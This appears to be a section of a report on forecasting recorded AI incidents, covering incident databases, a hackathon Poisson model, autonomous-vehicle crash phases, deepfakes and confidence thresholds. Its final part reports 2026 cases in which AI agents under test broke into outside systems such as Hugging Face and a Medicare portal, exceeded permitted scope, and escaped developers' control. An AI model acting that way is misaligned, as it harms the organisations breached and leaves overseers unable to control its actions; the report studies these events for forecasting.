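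The participants did revise their broader expectations a little. Over nine months, experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, from 7.50 to 7.89. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

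Todd's record since his correction is short. His LiveCodeBench forecast of 23% was much too low. He made it in a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, about when he says he had fixed his mistakes. His forecast of a 6-hour time horizon looked on track in October 2026. He acknowledges that his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, also moved to a faster trend in early 2026, and her March guess about the time horizon may turn out far too high. If growth slows, everyone who has adopted the faster trend will again be wrong in the same direction, this time by forecasting too high.

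## Forecasting the number of recorded AI incidents

A forecast of the number of AI incidents has to specify a database, because the totals in the two best-known ones differ by a factor of six. Nobody seems to have tested a confidence threshold on these counts. The closest evidence is a backtest of one model over three years, so the case for using a threshold here rests mostly on inference.

### Two databases with very different totals

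The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open collection of cases in which AI allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Members of the public submit news articles and other documents, and human editors decide what to include. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to find cases in the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the database, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

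The AI Incident Database defines incidents more broadly than the OECD does, which should make its total larger relative to the OECD's, not smaller. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as involving actual harm and a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database has no separate category for hazards and counts near misses as incidents.

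The main reason is probably how the OECD collects its data. A news service groups articles into events, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same case is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

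The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also covers a very wide range of events. Its hazards for November 2026 included a German official's prediction that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. One incident was Anthropic's Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes. Another entry combined four cases of South Korean students using smart glasses to cheat in exams. That entry is dated November 2026, although its summary dates the cases to 2023.

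*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) includes among its unsolved problems whether a repeated failure should count as one incident or many. Anyone forecasting a total has to know how the database's maintainers will count such failures.

### The hackathon forecast

In November 2025 a team won a forecasting hackathon held by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, with a forecast of yearly totals in the AI Incident Database. The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. In simplified form, its model was

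expected count = exp(*a* + *b* × year + *c* × years since 2021),

where *c* allows growth to change in 2021, when the number of recorded incidents began to rise faster. Without that term, the expected count would grow by the same percentage every year. The team gave recent years more weight and adjusted the results to prevent falling totals. The model's confidence that incidents won't decline is therefore an assumption, and a forecaster shouldn't publish it as a confident forecast.

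The team estimated the total for the unfinished year by scaling up the count so far. If the database had 240 incidents by the end of October, and past years had reached 80% of their total by then, the estimate for the full year would be 300. This estimate is probably too low, because late reports have already arrived for past years but not for the current one. The team acknowledged the problem and left it to future work.

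A second model divided each total among seven types of risk. The table shows four of them.

| Type of risk | Recorded in 2024 | Estimate for 2025 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 83 | 76 | 691 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 64 | 419 |
| AI system failures | 40 | 42 | 206 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4 | 20 | 82 |
| All seven types | 215 | 302 | 1,902 |

The 90% prediction interval for the 2030 total runs from about 1,250 to 2,500.

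The forecasts by type are less reliable than the total. Socioeconomic and environmental harm jumps from 4 incidents to 20 in one year, possibly because the model's smoothing mixes in an equal split among the seven types. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models assign the type labels, and that MIT has compared their labels with those of human experts on only ten incidents. MIT also plans to relabel the whole database with a newer model, which could change the count for every type even if no incidents are added.

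### Why Poisson intervals are too narrow

If incidents occur independently and the expected number is known, the yearly total follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With an expected total of 302, the standard deviation is about 17 and the 90% interval is about 273 to 331.

Real incidents are less regular. A new deepfake tool can lead to a dozen scams in a month. The count also depends on the people who submit cases, and the team noted that a single person had compiled half the reports in the database. If that person stopped, the number of recorded incidents could fall sharply even if AI did just as much harm.

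Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. Suppose the underlying rate varies by 20% from year to year for reasons outside the model. The standard deviation becomes

√(302 + (0.2 × 302)²) ≈ 63,

and the 90% interval widens to roughly 199 to 405. Under the pure Poisson assumption, 362 incidents would be a less than one-in-a-thousand surprise. With the extra variation, 362 is within one standard deviation of the forecast.

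The team allowed for this by simulating growth with a negative binomial distribution, which has a larger variance than the Poisson. The extra variance matters more at higher counts, because Poisson noise shrinks relative to the total. For 2030, a Poisson distribution would give an interval of only about 1,830 to 1,974.

The team also ran a backtest, predicting each year's incidents from 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. The model predicted 91, 120 and 204 incidents, all below the actual numbers of 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a baseline that scaled up the average of the previous three years. But the baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, and the model had the lower average error only because the baseline was off by 55 in 2024.

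The actual count was within the team's 90% interval in all three years, but this isn't evidence that the intervals are calibrated, because the team had used the same three years to adjust the intervals' width. A narrower setting missed the 2023 count, so the team chose one that captured all three counts. Even without this adjustment, intervals with a true hit rate of only 50% would capture all three outcomes 12.5% of the time if the outcomes were independent.

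The backtest also tested only one-year-ahead forecasts, while the headline forecast is for 2030. The team turned off the adjustment for unfinished years during the backtest, so it did not test the method used for the 2025 estimate.

### An error in the latest count

The team gave two different figures for the number of incidents in 2025. Their table of forecasts lists 302, but in the text they compare 2030 with "215 after assimilation", meaning after adjusting for the unfinished year. Since 215 is also the recorded number for 2024, the team probably used the wrong year. The headline claim of a 6- to 11-fold increase by 2030 is measured from 215. Measured from 302, the same interval is a 4- to 8-fold increase.

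Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI data, reports 362 incidents for 2025. Stanford HAI uses the same database as the team and also counts incidents rather than news reports about them. The previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), reports 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023, which implies 149 for 2023. The team also counted 149 for 2023, but only 215 for 2024.

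The two sources therefore seem to count the same thing, but from different versions of the data. Stanford HAI notes that the database keeps changing, including for past years. The team may also have lost some incidents when it combined the database with MIT's risk labels, if the newest incidents had no label yet. If the team's data for 2025 were incomplete by the same proportion as for 2024, Stanford HAI's 362 would correspond to about 334 in the team's data. The estimate of 302 would then be about 10% too low, or 17% too low without that correction. Either error is fairly large for a forecast made when most of the year was over.

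How much this matters for 2030 depends on whether the latest count also affects the growth rate. The first forecast in the table keeps the team's implied growth of 44.5% a year. The second, cruder forecast repeats the growth from 2024 to 2025 for five more years.

| Count for 2025 | 2030 with the team's growth rate | 2030 repeating the latest growth |
|---|---|---|
| 302 (team's estimate) | 1,900 | 1,650 |
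| 334 (adjusted to the team's data) | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| 362 (Stanford HAI) | 2,300 | 3,300 |

With a fixed growth rate, raising the 2025 count by 11% raises the 2030 forecast by 11%. If the growth rate is calculated from the latest two counts, the same correction raises the forecast by 83%, because it applies once to the starting point and again to each of the five years of growth. The team's model uses many years of data, so the effect on its forecast should be between these two.

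The upper end of the team's 90% interval, 2,500 incidents, corresponds to growth of about 53% a year from 302. According to Stanford HAI's figures, the count grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, so the interval excludes a continuation of that trend. Growth may well slow, partly because human editors have to review every submission, but a forecaster would need a strong reason to put less than a 5% chance on the trend continuing.

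### Scenarios without probabilities

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projects the OECD's monthly counts of incidents and hazards forward. The counts averaged about 20 a month in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The paper uses exponential smoothing, which moves an estimate part of the way towards each new observation. If the estimate is 500, the next month has 844 and the weight on new data is 0.3, the estimate rises to 603. Versions that allow for growth also estimate a slope and update it in the same way.

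In Cebrian and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030, the number of recorded incidents falls below its current level under strong regulation, reaches around 1,000 a month under moderate growth, and exceeds 2,500 a month under unchecked adoption. The last figure is easy to confuse with the hackathon team's 2,500, which is for a whole year and a different database.

A scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, while a probability forecast states how likely an outcome is. Cebrian and colleagues gave no probabilities, so their scenarios can't be given a Brier score or checked against a confidence threshold. Almost any count in 2030 would match one of the scenarios or fall between two. A forecaster could turn them into a forecast by giving, for example, a 15% chance of a decline, 70% of growth to at most 2,500 a month and 15% of more than that. With an 80% threshold, the forecaster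 could then claim that the count won't exceed 2,500 (85%), but not that it will grow to at most 2,500 (70%).

Scenarios can still be useful for planning. Cebrian and colleagues used theirs to argue that regulators should prepare for more reports than they can handle, which is good advice even if the worst case has only a modest probability. The hackathon team blurred the distinction between scenarios and forecasts by calling the ends of its 90% interval the best and worst cases, although one outcome in ten should fall outside such an interval.

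The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, just after the data for the projection ended. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the old system as a classifier trained on 766 examples of incidents and 996 of other events. In testing, 89% of the events it labelled as incidents were incidents. But incidents made up 72% of the test examples and are a small fraction of AI news, so that share was probably lower in practice.

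The OECD then began relabelling its older entries with the new method, which seems to have lowered the earlier peak. Stanford HAI's chart shows only the incidents in the OECD's data, and its highest month is January 2026, with 435. Incidents make up about 63% of all entries in Mengesha and colleagues' totals. If that share also applied in early 2024, the old peak of 844 entries would have included more than 530 incidents.

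The current rate is hard to compare with the scenarios for the same reason. The OECD had recorded about 14,857 incidents and hazards by mid-May 2026 and 18,935 by mid-November, an increase of roughly 680 a month. That is about two thirds of the 1,000 a month in the middle scenario. But some of the increase may be older events that the OECD added later, and the new system might have counted far fewer than 844 in early 2024.

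### A four-month question about health care

A question with a short deadline and a fixed data source avoids some of these problems. On 11 February 2026, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open invited people to predict the OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards in health care, drugs and biotechnology from February to May (*How many total AI incidents and hazards*, 2026). The rules specified which chart and filter would settle the question. The count for the same months was 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025. On the opening day, the crowd gave these probabilities.

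| Incidents and hazards, February–May 2026 | Crowd's probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% |
| 75–104 | 7% |
| 105–134 | 72.5% |
| 135–164 | 18.5% |
| 165 or more | 2% |

It is unclear which range the final count fell into.

The crowd expected much slower growth than in the previous year. Another 75% increase would have brought the count to about 180, in a range the crowd gave a 2% chance. The range it considered most likely fits the simpler assumption that the OECD would keep recording 32 cases a month, as it had in May 2025, which would give 128 over four months.

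With an 80% confidence threshold, the crowd would have made no forecast about the exact range. This may be a poor measure of how much the crowd knew. Under a Poisson distribution, even someone who knew that the expected count was exactly 119.5, the middle of the favourite range, could give that range only about an 83% chance. With any overdispersion, the chance would probably fall below 80%.

But the same probabilities imply a 93% chance of at least 105 cases and a 98% chance of fewer than 165. Both are well above the threshold, and a health regulator planning its staffing may need only a maximum.

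### When high confidence would be justified

As with METR's trends, uncertainty about the growth rate matters much less over a short period. The hackathon team's interval for 2030 implies growth of between 33% and 53% a year from 302 incidents. Those two rates give counts about 5% apart after four months, but after five years the higher count is twice the lower.

The period also needs to contain enough events. If the expected count is 362, chance alone gives a 90% interval of about 9% in either direction. If it is 30, the interval is about 30% in either direction, and if it is 4, as in the smallest of the hackathon team's categories, the interval runs from 1 to 8. A one-month forecast for one type of risk could therefore be more uncertain than a one-year forecast for the whole database, and rare, severe incidents are even harder to forecast.

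A confident forecast also requires the collection method to stay the same, so forecasters should specify which copy of the database will be used to check the forecast. Late reports mostly raise the count, which makes a forecast of "at least 400" safer over time and one of "at most 400" riskier. Relabelling can raise or lower the count.

Media attention also shifts. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the news into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage is rising for some, falling for others and intermittent for the rest. The intermittent themes seem the hardest to forecast confidently.

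Researchers could test whether a confidence threshold helps by using the AI Incident Database's weekly copies, which go back to March 2021. They would forecast each quarter's count using only the copy available at the time, then compare the errors of forecasts whose intervals were narrow relative to the count with the errors of the rest. The test would cover only about 20 quarters, many of them from the same period of rapid growth.

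Mengesha and colleagues have built abstention into a method for judging past trends. Since raw incident counts also depend on how much people use AI, the researchers estimate harm and use separately. They abstain if the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, or if experts can't agree on a range. They simulate the remaining uncertainty and treat changes too small to matter as unclassifiable.

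For chatbots and self-harm, the simulation gave a 58.6% chance that harm per use had fallen from 2024 to 2025 while use grew, a 9.8% chance that harm per use had risen, and a 31.6% chance that the trend was unclassifiable. These figures depend on the researchers' rough guesses about how wrong their estimates might be. With an 80% threshold, they would have reported no trend, even though both years were already over. They also found the trends for cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable.

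## Autonomous-vehicle incidents checked against mandatory reports

People who forecast recorded AI incidents can usually check their forecasts only against the news-based databases they started from. Self-driving cars allow a stricter check because companies that test them in California must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and report their test mileage annually. Abraham, Chen and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

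They classified past months and applied no confidence threshold, so this is only an indirect test of forecasting when confident. But a forecaster who can't tell from the record whether last month was dangerous is unlikely to predict the next month from it.

### Why a recorded count rises

The number of recorded incidents is harm per mile times miles driven times the chance that someone records an incident. In this invented example, recorded crashes double while driving becomes safer.

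| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 10 | 8 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 20 million |
| Crashes | 100 | 160 |
| Share of crashes recorded | 20% | 25% |
| Recorded crashes | 20 | 40 |

The share of incidents that a database records can change a lot for minor reasons. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps an incident must pass to be included. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record and report it, and then the database's maintainers have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition. If 70% of incidents pass each step, about 12% reach the database. If that rises to 75% at each step, about 18% do, and the recorded count grows by half with no change in actual harm.

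Mengesha and colleagues also give a real example of reports nearly doubling while the rate per mile fell. US companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency, and these reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. The same crash can appear in more than one report, but duplicates would distort the trend only if they became more or less common.

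The mileage is much less certain than the number of reports. For 2025, the researchers estimated the industry's total miles by scaling up those of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only the lower share would give about 4.4 reports per million miles, and using only the higher one would give about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the rate does seem to have fallen, unless the 2024 mileage is badly wrong.

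Their method gives a 91% probability that exposure rose while harm per mile fell, which would pass an 80% confidence threshold. But that probability depends on their rough guess that there is a 95% chance each year's true mileage is within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate. With a factor of 2, the same formula gives just over 60%, so a forecaster using that threshold would have to withhold the claim.

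### From news reports to phases

The AI Incident Database contained 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, described in 565 media reports. No month had more than four, and 73 of the 128 months (57%) had none.

The delay between an incident and a report averaged 170 days, but a few very long delays make this average misleading. On the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted, half of the reports arrive within 17 days and about one in eight takes more than a year. Some late reports may be follow-up articles about incidents already in the database, so the delay before an incident first appears may be shorter.

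To correct for the delay, they scaled up the counts for recent months, much as the hackathon team did for its unfinished year. This is a form of nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete data. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides for a government workshop, presents the project as nowcasting.

The correction multiplies monthly counts, so a month with no recorded incidents stays at zero. It also covers only the latest six months, and 95% of reports supposedly arrive within that time. The fitted curve implies only about 82%, so either the curve is wrong or the correction stops too early.

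The researchers then divided incidents by miles driven. California's mileage data covered 48 months, from December 2020 to November 2024, with 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The monthly count was almost flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. That would be a large drop over four years, but the p-value was 0.27, so it could easily be chance. The rate is also questionable because the incidents came from several states and the miles only from California. For the months without mileage data, the researchers had to use raw counts, which can't distinguish more dangerous cars from more driving.

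They also fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each month is in one of several unobserved states, that states tend to persist, and that each state produces a typical number of incidents. For example, a calm state might average 0.3 incidents a month and an elevated state 2. Based on earlier months, the model might give the coming month an 80% chance of being calm. If the month then has two incidents, which are about eight times as likely in the elevated state, the odds of that state rise from 1:4 to about 2:1, or 67%. If the month has none, the probability of the calm state rises to 96%.

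The 67% is the probability that the month belongs to the elevated state, given the recorded counts and assuming the model is right. It isn't the probability that the cars had become more dangerous, or that California's collision reports would show the same thing. If journalists had simply started covering minor crashes, the model could give just as high a probability.

The model had six states, but the monthly counts in its data took only five values, zero to four. Abraham and colleagues report that the fit failed because the states tended to match single counts. The model would then assign a month with two incidents to a "two incidents" state with near certainty, which would give a forecaster no information beyond the count itself. They kept six states to match their six phases and recommend that future work use a model designed for counts.

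The phases came from fixed rules based on how a month's count compares with the long-run average and whether counts have been rising over three months. The rules didn't use the model's probabilities.

| Phase | Recorded incidents | Months |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | None | 73 |
| Rare mitigated | Low, not rising | 0 |
| Rare occurrence | Low, rising | 0 |
| Endemic mitigated | Moderate, not rising | 26 |
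| Rapid expansion | Rising, at any level | 16 |
| Endemic unmitigated | High, not rising | 13 |

Two phases are empty because the average is only 0.6 incidents a month, which puts any month with an incident above average. The split between "moderate" and "high" is also sensitive to the choice of threshold. A month with one incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above the average. The researchers say they set the threshold at 0.3, which would make such a month "high", but the totals in the table match their results for a threshold of 0.5. Switching between the two thresholds reclassifies 26 months, a fifth of the record.

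### Agreement with California's reports

When Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules to California's collision reports, the two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck. Given how often each phase appeared in each record, unrelated labels would match 9.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the labels achieved:

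(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mengesha and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.56 among three people who judged whether database entries matched a question about autonomous-vehicle injuries. That task was much easier, but the comparison gives some idea of how low 0.062 is.

The researchers date the overlap between the records from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but calculate their figures from 85 months without explaining the difference. This probably doesn't change the conclusion. The reported 15.3% agreement is 13 matching months out of 85, and even if all 11 extra months were wrongly counted as mismatches, removing them would raise agreement only to 18%.

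Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 months in which the database had no incidents. The rules labelled these months "no evidenced occurrence", a label California's reports never received because they recorded at least one collision every month. The two records matched in 13 of the other 39 months, or 33%. Chance would give about 21% if California's phases occurred in the same proportions in those months as overall. A forecaster who abstained in the months without database incidents would have more than doubled the rate of agreement, but two thirds of the remaining labels would still have been wrong.

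Reporting delay doesn't seem to be the main cause. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. It reached 0.20 after allowing for a two-month lag in the media record, but no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant.

Media attention can even move the database's count in the wrong direction. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and the company then suspended its operations. Cruise had been one of California's two largest sources of collisions, and its reported collisions there fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database's count rose slightly over the following six months, which the researchers attribute to a surge in coverage. A forecaster who relied on the database would have seen a slightly worsening problem.

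California's reports are a better measure of collisions but an imperfect measure of danger. They include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, up to 22 in a month, while the database also includes near misses and events in other states. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the two records count different things. The low kappa is strong evidence that news reports are a poor guide to the number of collisions in California, but weaker evidence about serious crashes, which journalists are more likely to notice.

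Reporting requirements can also change. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the new rules expand collision reporting, require data on miles travelled, and add reports of system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. They also allow heavy driverless trucks in the state. The mileage data should help forecasters, but a higher collision count under the new rules may partly reflect the broader reporting.

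### The missing test of confidence

For a selective forecaster, the overall kappa matters less than whether the more confident labels were more accurate, which Abraham and colleagues don't report. The phases in their comparison had no probabilities, and the hidden Markov model broke down, so its probabilities are a poor substitute.

A better version of the test would use a model suited to small counts and give it only the reports available at the end of each month. Researchers could then compare the error in months when the most likely phase has a probability of at least 80% with the error across all months. They would need to set that threshold in advance and use California's collisions per mile, rather than the raw number of collisions, as the benchmark.

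A confidence threshold might make things worse here. In the two-state example, the model was most confident about the month with no recorded incidents. If the same were true of the real record, a high threshold would mostly keep the empty months, where the labels could never match California's. The model would be confident because no incidents were recorded, even if some had occurred.

The researchers made one real forecast, using a standard time-series method. It predicted 0.8 recorded incidents in each of the 12 months after February 2025, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5, and they labelled every one of those months "endemic mitigated". The negative lower bound is impossible for a count. The labels are also misleading, because the forecast is an average and the phases depend on individual months. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, about 45% of months will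 have none and fall into "no evidenced occurrence". A forecaster should instead give a probability for each phase, and none would be likely to reach 80% here.

### Expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics from an incident database aren't enough, and propose that panels of experts decide the phase using the models, the incident reports and their own knowledge of the industry. They could know, for example, that a company had just doubled its fleet or left the state.

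To show how this might work, they read the database's reports themselves. They excluded Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising the car, and concentrated on California, where most of the driving took place. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They say two of these match the most important shifts in California's reports, which the statistics had missed.

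The evidence for this is thin. An algorithm for detecting abrupt changes found five in California's collision counts, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The dates from the expert reading fell within six months of one of these changes and within two months of another. The same algorithm found three changes in the database, and two of them (February 2021 and November 2024) fell in the same months as California's. The expert reading may have identified the more important changes, but it didn't find more changes than the algorithm did.

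The researchers did the reading themselves and already knew what had happened to Cruise. They gave no probabilities and didn't assign a phase to every month, so nobody can calculate a kappa for them to compare with 0.062. If journalists don't report a rise in collisions, a panel of experts reading the same news reports can detect it only from information outside the database.

Another weakness is the researchers' assumption that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, which led them to conclude that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect miles driven. This is plausible and fits the federal figures. But an expert who starts from this assumption will tend to attribute incidents caused by a faulty software update to more miles driven, and so miss the kind of change that a safety regulator most needs to hear about.

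In a fairer trial, outside experts would estimate the probability of each phase every quarter, before California publishes its data. Half could see only the news reports, and the other half could also see the model's output. After a few years, researchers could check whether the experts did better than the model alone and whether their confident judgments were more accurate than their other ones.

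### Deepfakes, where no such check exists

Abraham and colleagues applied a similar method to 296 deepfake incidents recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. Reporting these incidents is not mandatory, and nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. The researchers used the number of users who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a stand-in for exposure, and adjusted for media attention using Google searches for "deepfake".

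The researchers found a lasting rise in March 2022, after which their adjusted measure of risk stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. The rise still appeared after many changes to the settings, although some moved its date to as early as September 2021. But this is a weaker test than the one for vehicles, because every version relied on the same news-based record. In the last eight months, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, while the adjusted risk was close to average. They can't tell whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or the bookmarks had grown faster than actual use.

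Forecasts for the following year depended heavily on the choice of model. One model predicted 2.6 incidents a month (95% interval 0 to 6), another 8.8 (5 to 12), and a third 16.4 (12 to 21). The lowest and highest intervals don't overlap, so at least one of these models was far too confident. A forecaster who abstains when models disagree, as with METR's three trends, would have withheld this forecast.

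## The 2026 breaches by AI agents and the forecasting of rare events

Deepfake incidents are frequent enough to count every month, but breaches by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, seemed much rarer. A forecaster searching the public record on 1 July 2026 would probably have found no cases of a developer's agents entering outside systems without authorisation. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all acknowledged such cases, including several from before July.

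Nobody seems to have tested a confidence threshold on forecasts of these breaches, so the breaches' implications for thresholds are inferred from their dates and some arithmetic.

### Breaches that became public months later

Most of the dates in the table come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The date of Hugging Face's disclosure comes from IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The others come from Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a post by OpenAI (2026). The company Irregular tests AI models' hacking skills for several developers.

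| Developer | Outside system | Date of event (2026) | Date of disclosure (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations | Earliest in April | 30 July |
| Google | Three unnamed companies | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
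| OpenAI | A website, during one of Irregular's tests | Not disclosed | 4 August |
| Meta | One unnamed outside service | Not disclosed | 5 August |

The breaches known to have happened before July took at least three months to become public. Hugging Face announced the July attack within five days of its start because it had noticed the intrusion itself. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

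Developers can also know about a breach weeks before the public does. Irregular told the developers about its cases in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, but Google confirmed its three only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need to announce them, and that Anthropic had by then reported a fourth incident.

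A looser definition of a breach would make the list longer. The Associated Press includes failed attempts to breach a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June, which the research lab Transluce couldn't confidently attribute to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI describes tests in late July in which the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 events where models exceeded their permitted scope, two involving an OpenAI model. Anyone forecasting breaches has to say in advance whether such cases count.

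### The base rate on 1 July

A forecaster who has never seen an event can't simply give it a 0% chance. A common solution is Laplace's rule of succession, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

chance of an event next month = (months with an event + 1) / (months observed + 2).

The rule assumes that, before any data, every monthly chance from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary months to the record, one with an event and one without. After 30 months with no recorded event, from January 2024 to June 2026, the rule gives a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of an event in July.

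The next table repeats the calculation for the same 30 months as the disclosures arrived.

| Date of the calculation | Months known to include a breach | Estimated monthly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | None | 1/32 = 3.1% |
| 30 July | April | 2/32 = 6.3% |
| 18 September | April and May | 3/32 = 9.4% |
| 24 September | April, May and June | 4/32 = 12.5% |

The estimate quadrupled although nothing new had happened in those 30 months. The scores of past forecasts changed too. Someone who had given a 3% chance of a breach in April would have had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0009 for that month until 30 July, when the score became 0.94.

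On 1 July, the forecaster could have allowed for reporting delay. If only one in five breaches becomes public promptly, the 3% is an estimate for promptly disclosed breaches alone, and the chance of any breach is about five times as high, or 16%. But nobody knew the right fraction at the time.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the chance stays the same throughout the record, which is doubtful here. Anthropic began running cybersecurity tests only in February 2025, so its models' clean record in 2024 is weak evidence about the risk from such tests. A record that starts in February 2025 covers 17 months, which changes the estimate on 1 July to 1/19, or 5%, and the estimate on 24 September to 4/19, or 21%.

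Even the September count may be too low. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time California filed the complaint on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK. Losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily lead to a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

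*AI agents are going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of possible effects on their systems and expected to notify more.

The disclosures after July don't show that breaches became more frequent that summer. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and had found all three of its incidents by the next day. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, as saying that Anthropic found the breaches because it started looking and that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is.

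### Many breaches from one fault

The table of breaches lists ten outside systems, but eight of them were breached in Irregular's tests. According to The Business Times, Irregular said those breaches were all part of the same issue. Because most of the organisations are unnamed, some of the eight may be the same system.

Laplace's rule treats each month as separate evidence about how often breaches occur. But if a fault in a test environment caused a breach in April and remained in place in May, a second breach mostly shows that nobody had fixed it, and is weak evidence of how often such faults arise. Counting the shared fault once and the Medicare case once gives 3/32, or 9.4%, instead of 12.5%. Wrongly counting all seven organisations from the first three rows as separate events would give 8/32, or 25%.

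The choice matters even more when a forecaster measures risk per test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to its three incidents. Four of the six affected the same organisation. The table shows the estimated chance, based on these figures, of at least one further event in the next 10,000 runs.

| What the forecaster counts as an event | Events in 141,006 runs | Chance in the next 10,000 runs |
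|---|---|---|
| Each run that led to a breach | 6 | 35% |
| Each incident | 3 | 19% |
| The shared fault | 1 | 7% |

All three estimates assume that future tests resemble past ones. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems, so the risk from this fault should now be close to zero. The forecaster needs to estimate how often new faults appear and how long they last before someone notices, and a single known fault is very little evidence about either.

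A shared fault also makes several breaches at once much more likely. Suppose each of four developers has a 3% chance of a breach in a given month. If their risks are independent, the chance that all four have one is less than one in a million. If they all depend on the same test environment, and it fails either for everyone or for no one, that chance is 3%. But the shared environment lowers the chance of at least one breach from 11% to 3%.

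### Confident forecasts that nothing will happen

Suppose the chance of a breach is 5% every month. As with any rare event, a forecaster who always says 5% clears an 80% confidence threshold every time with a confident "no". The expected Brier score is

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.

A baseline that forecasts the base rate gets exactly the same excellent-looking score, so the forecaster has shown no skill beyond knowing how rare breaches are.

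Now suppose the risk rises to 40% in one month and the forecaster recognises this. The forecaster is then 60% confident in "no" and 40% confident in "yes". Neither reaches the 80% threshold, so the forecaster makes no forecast in the month when a warning matters most, despite making one in each of the eleven quieter months.

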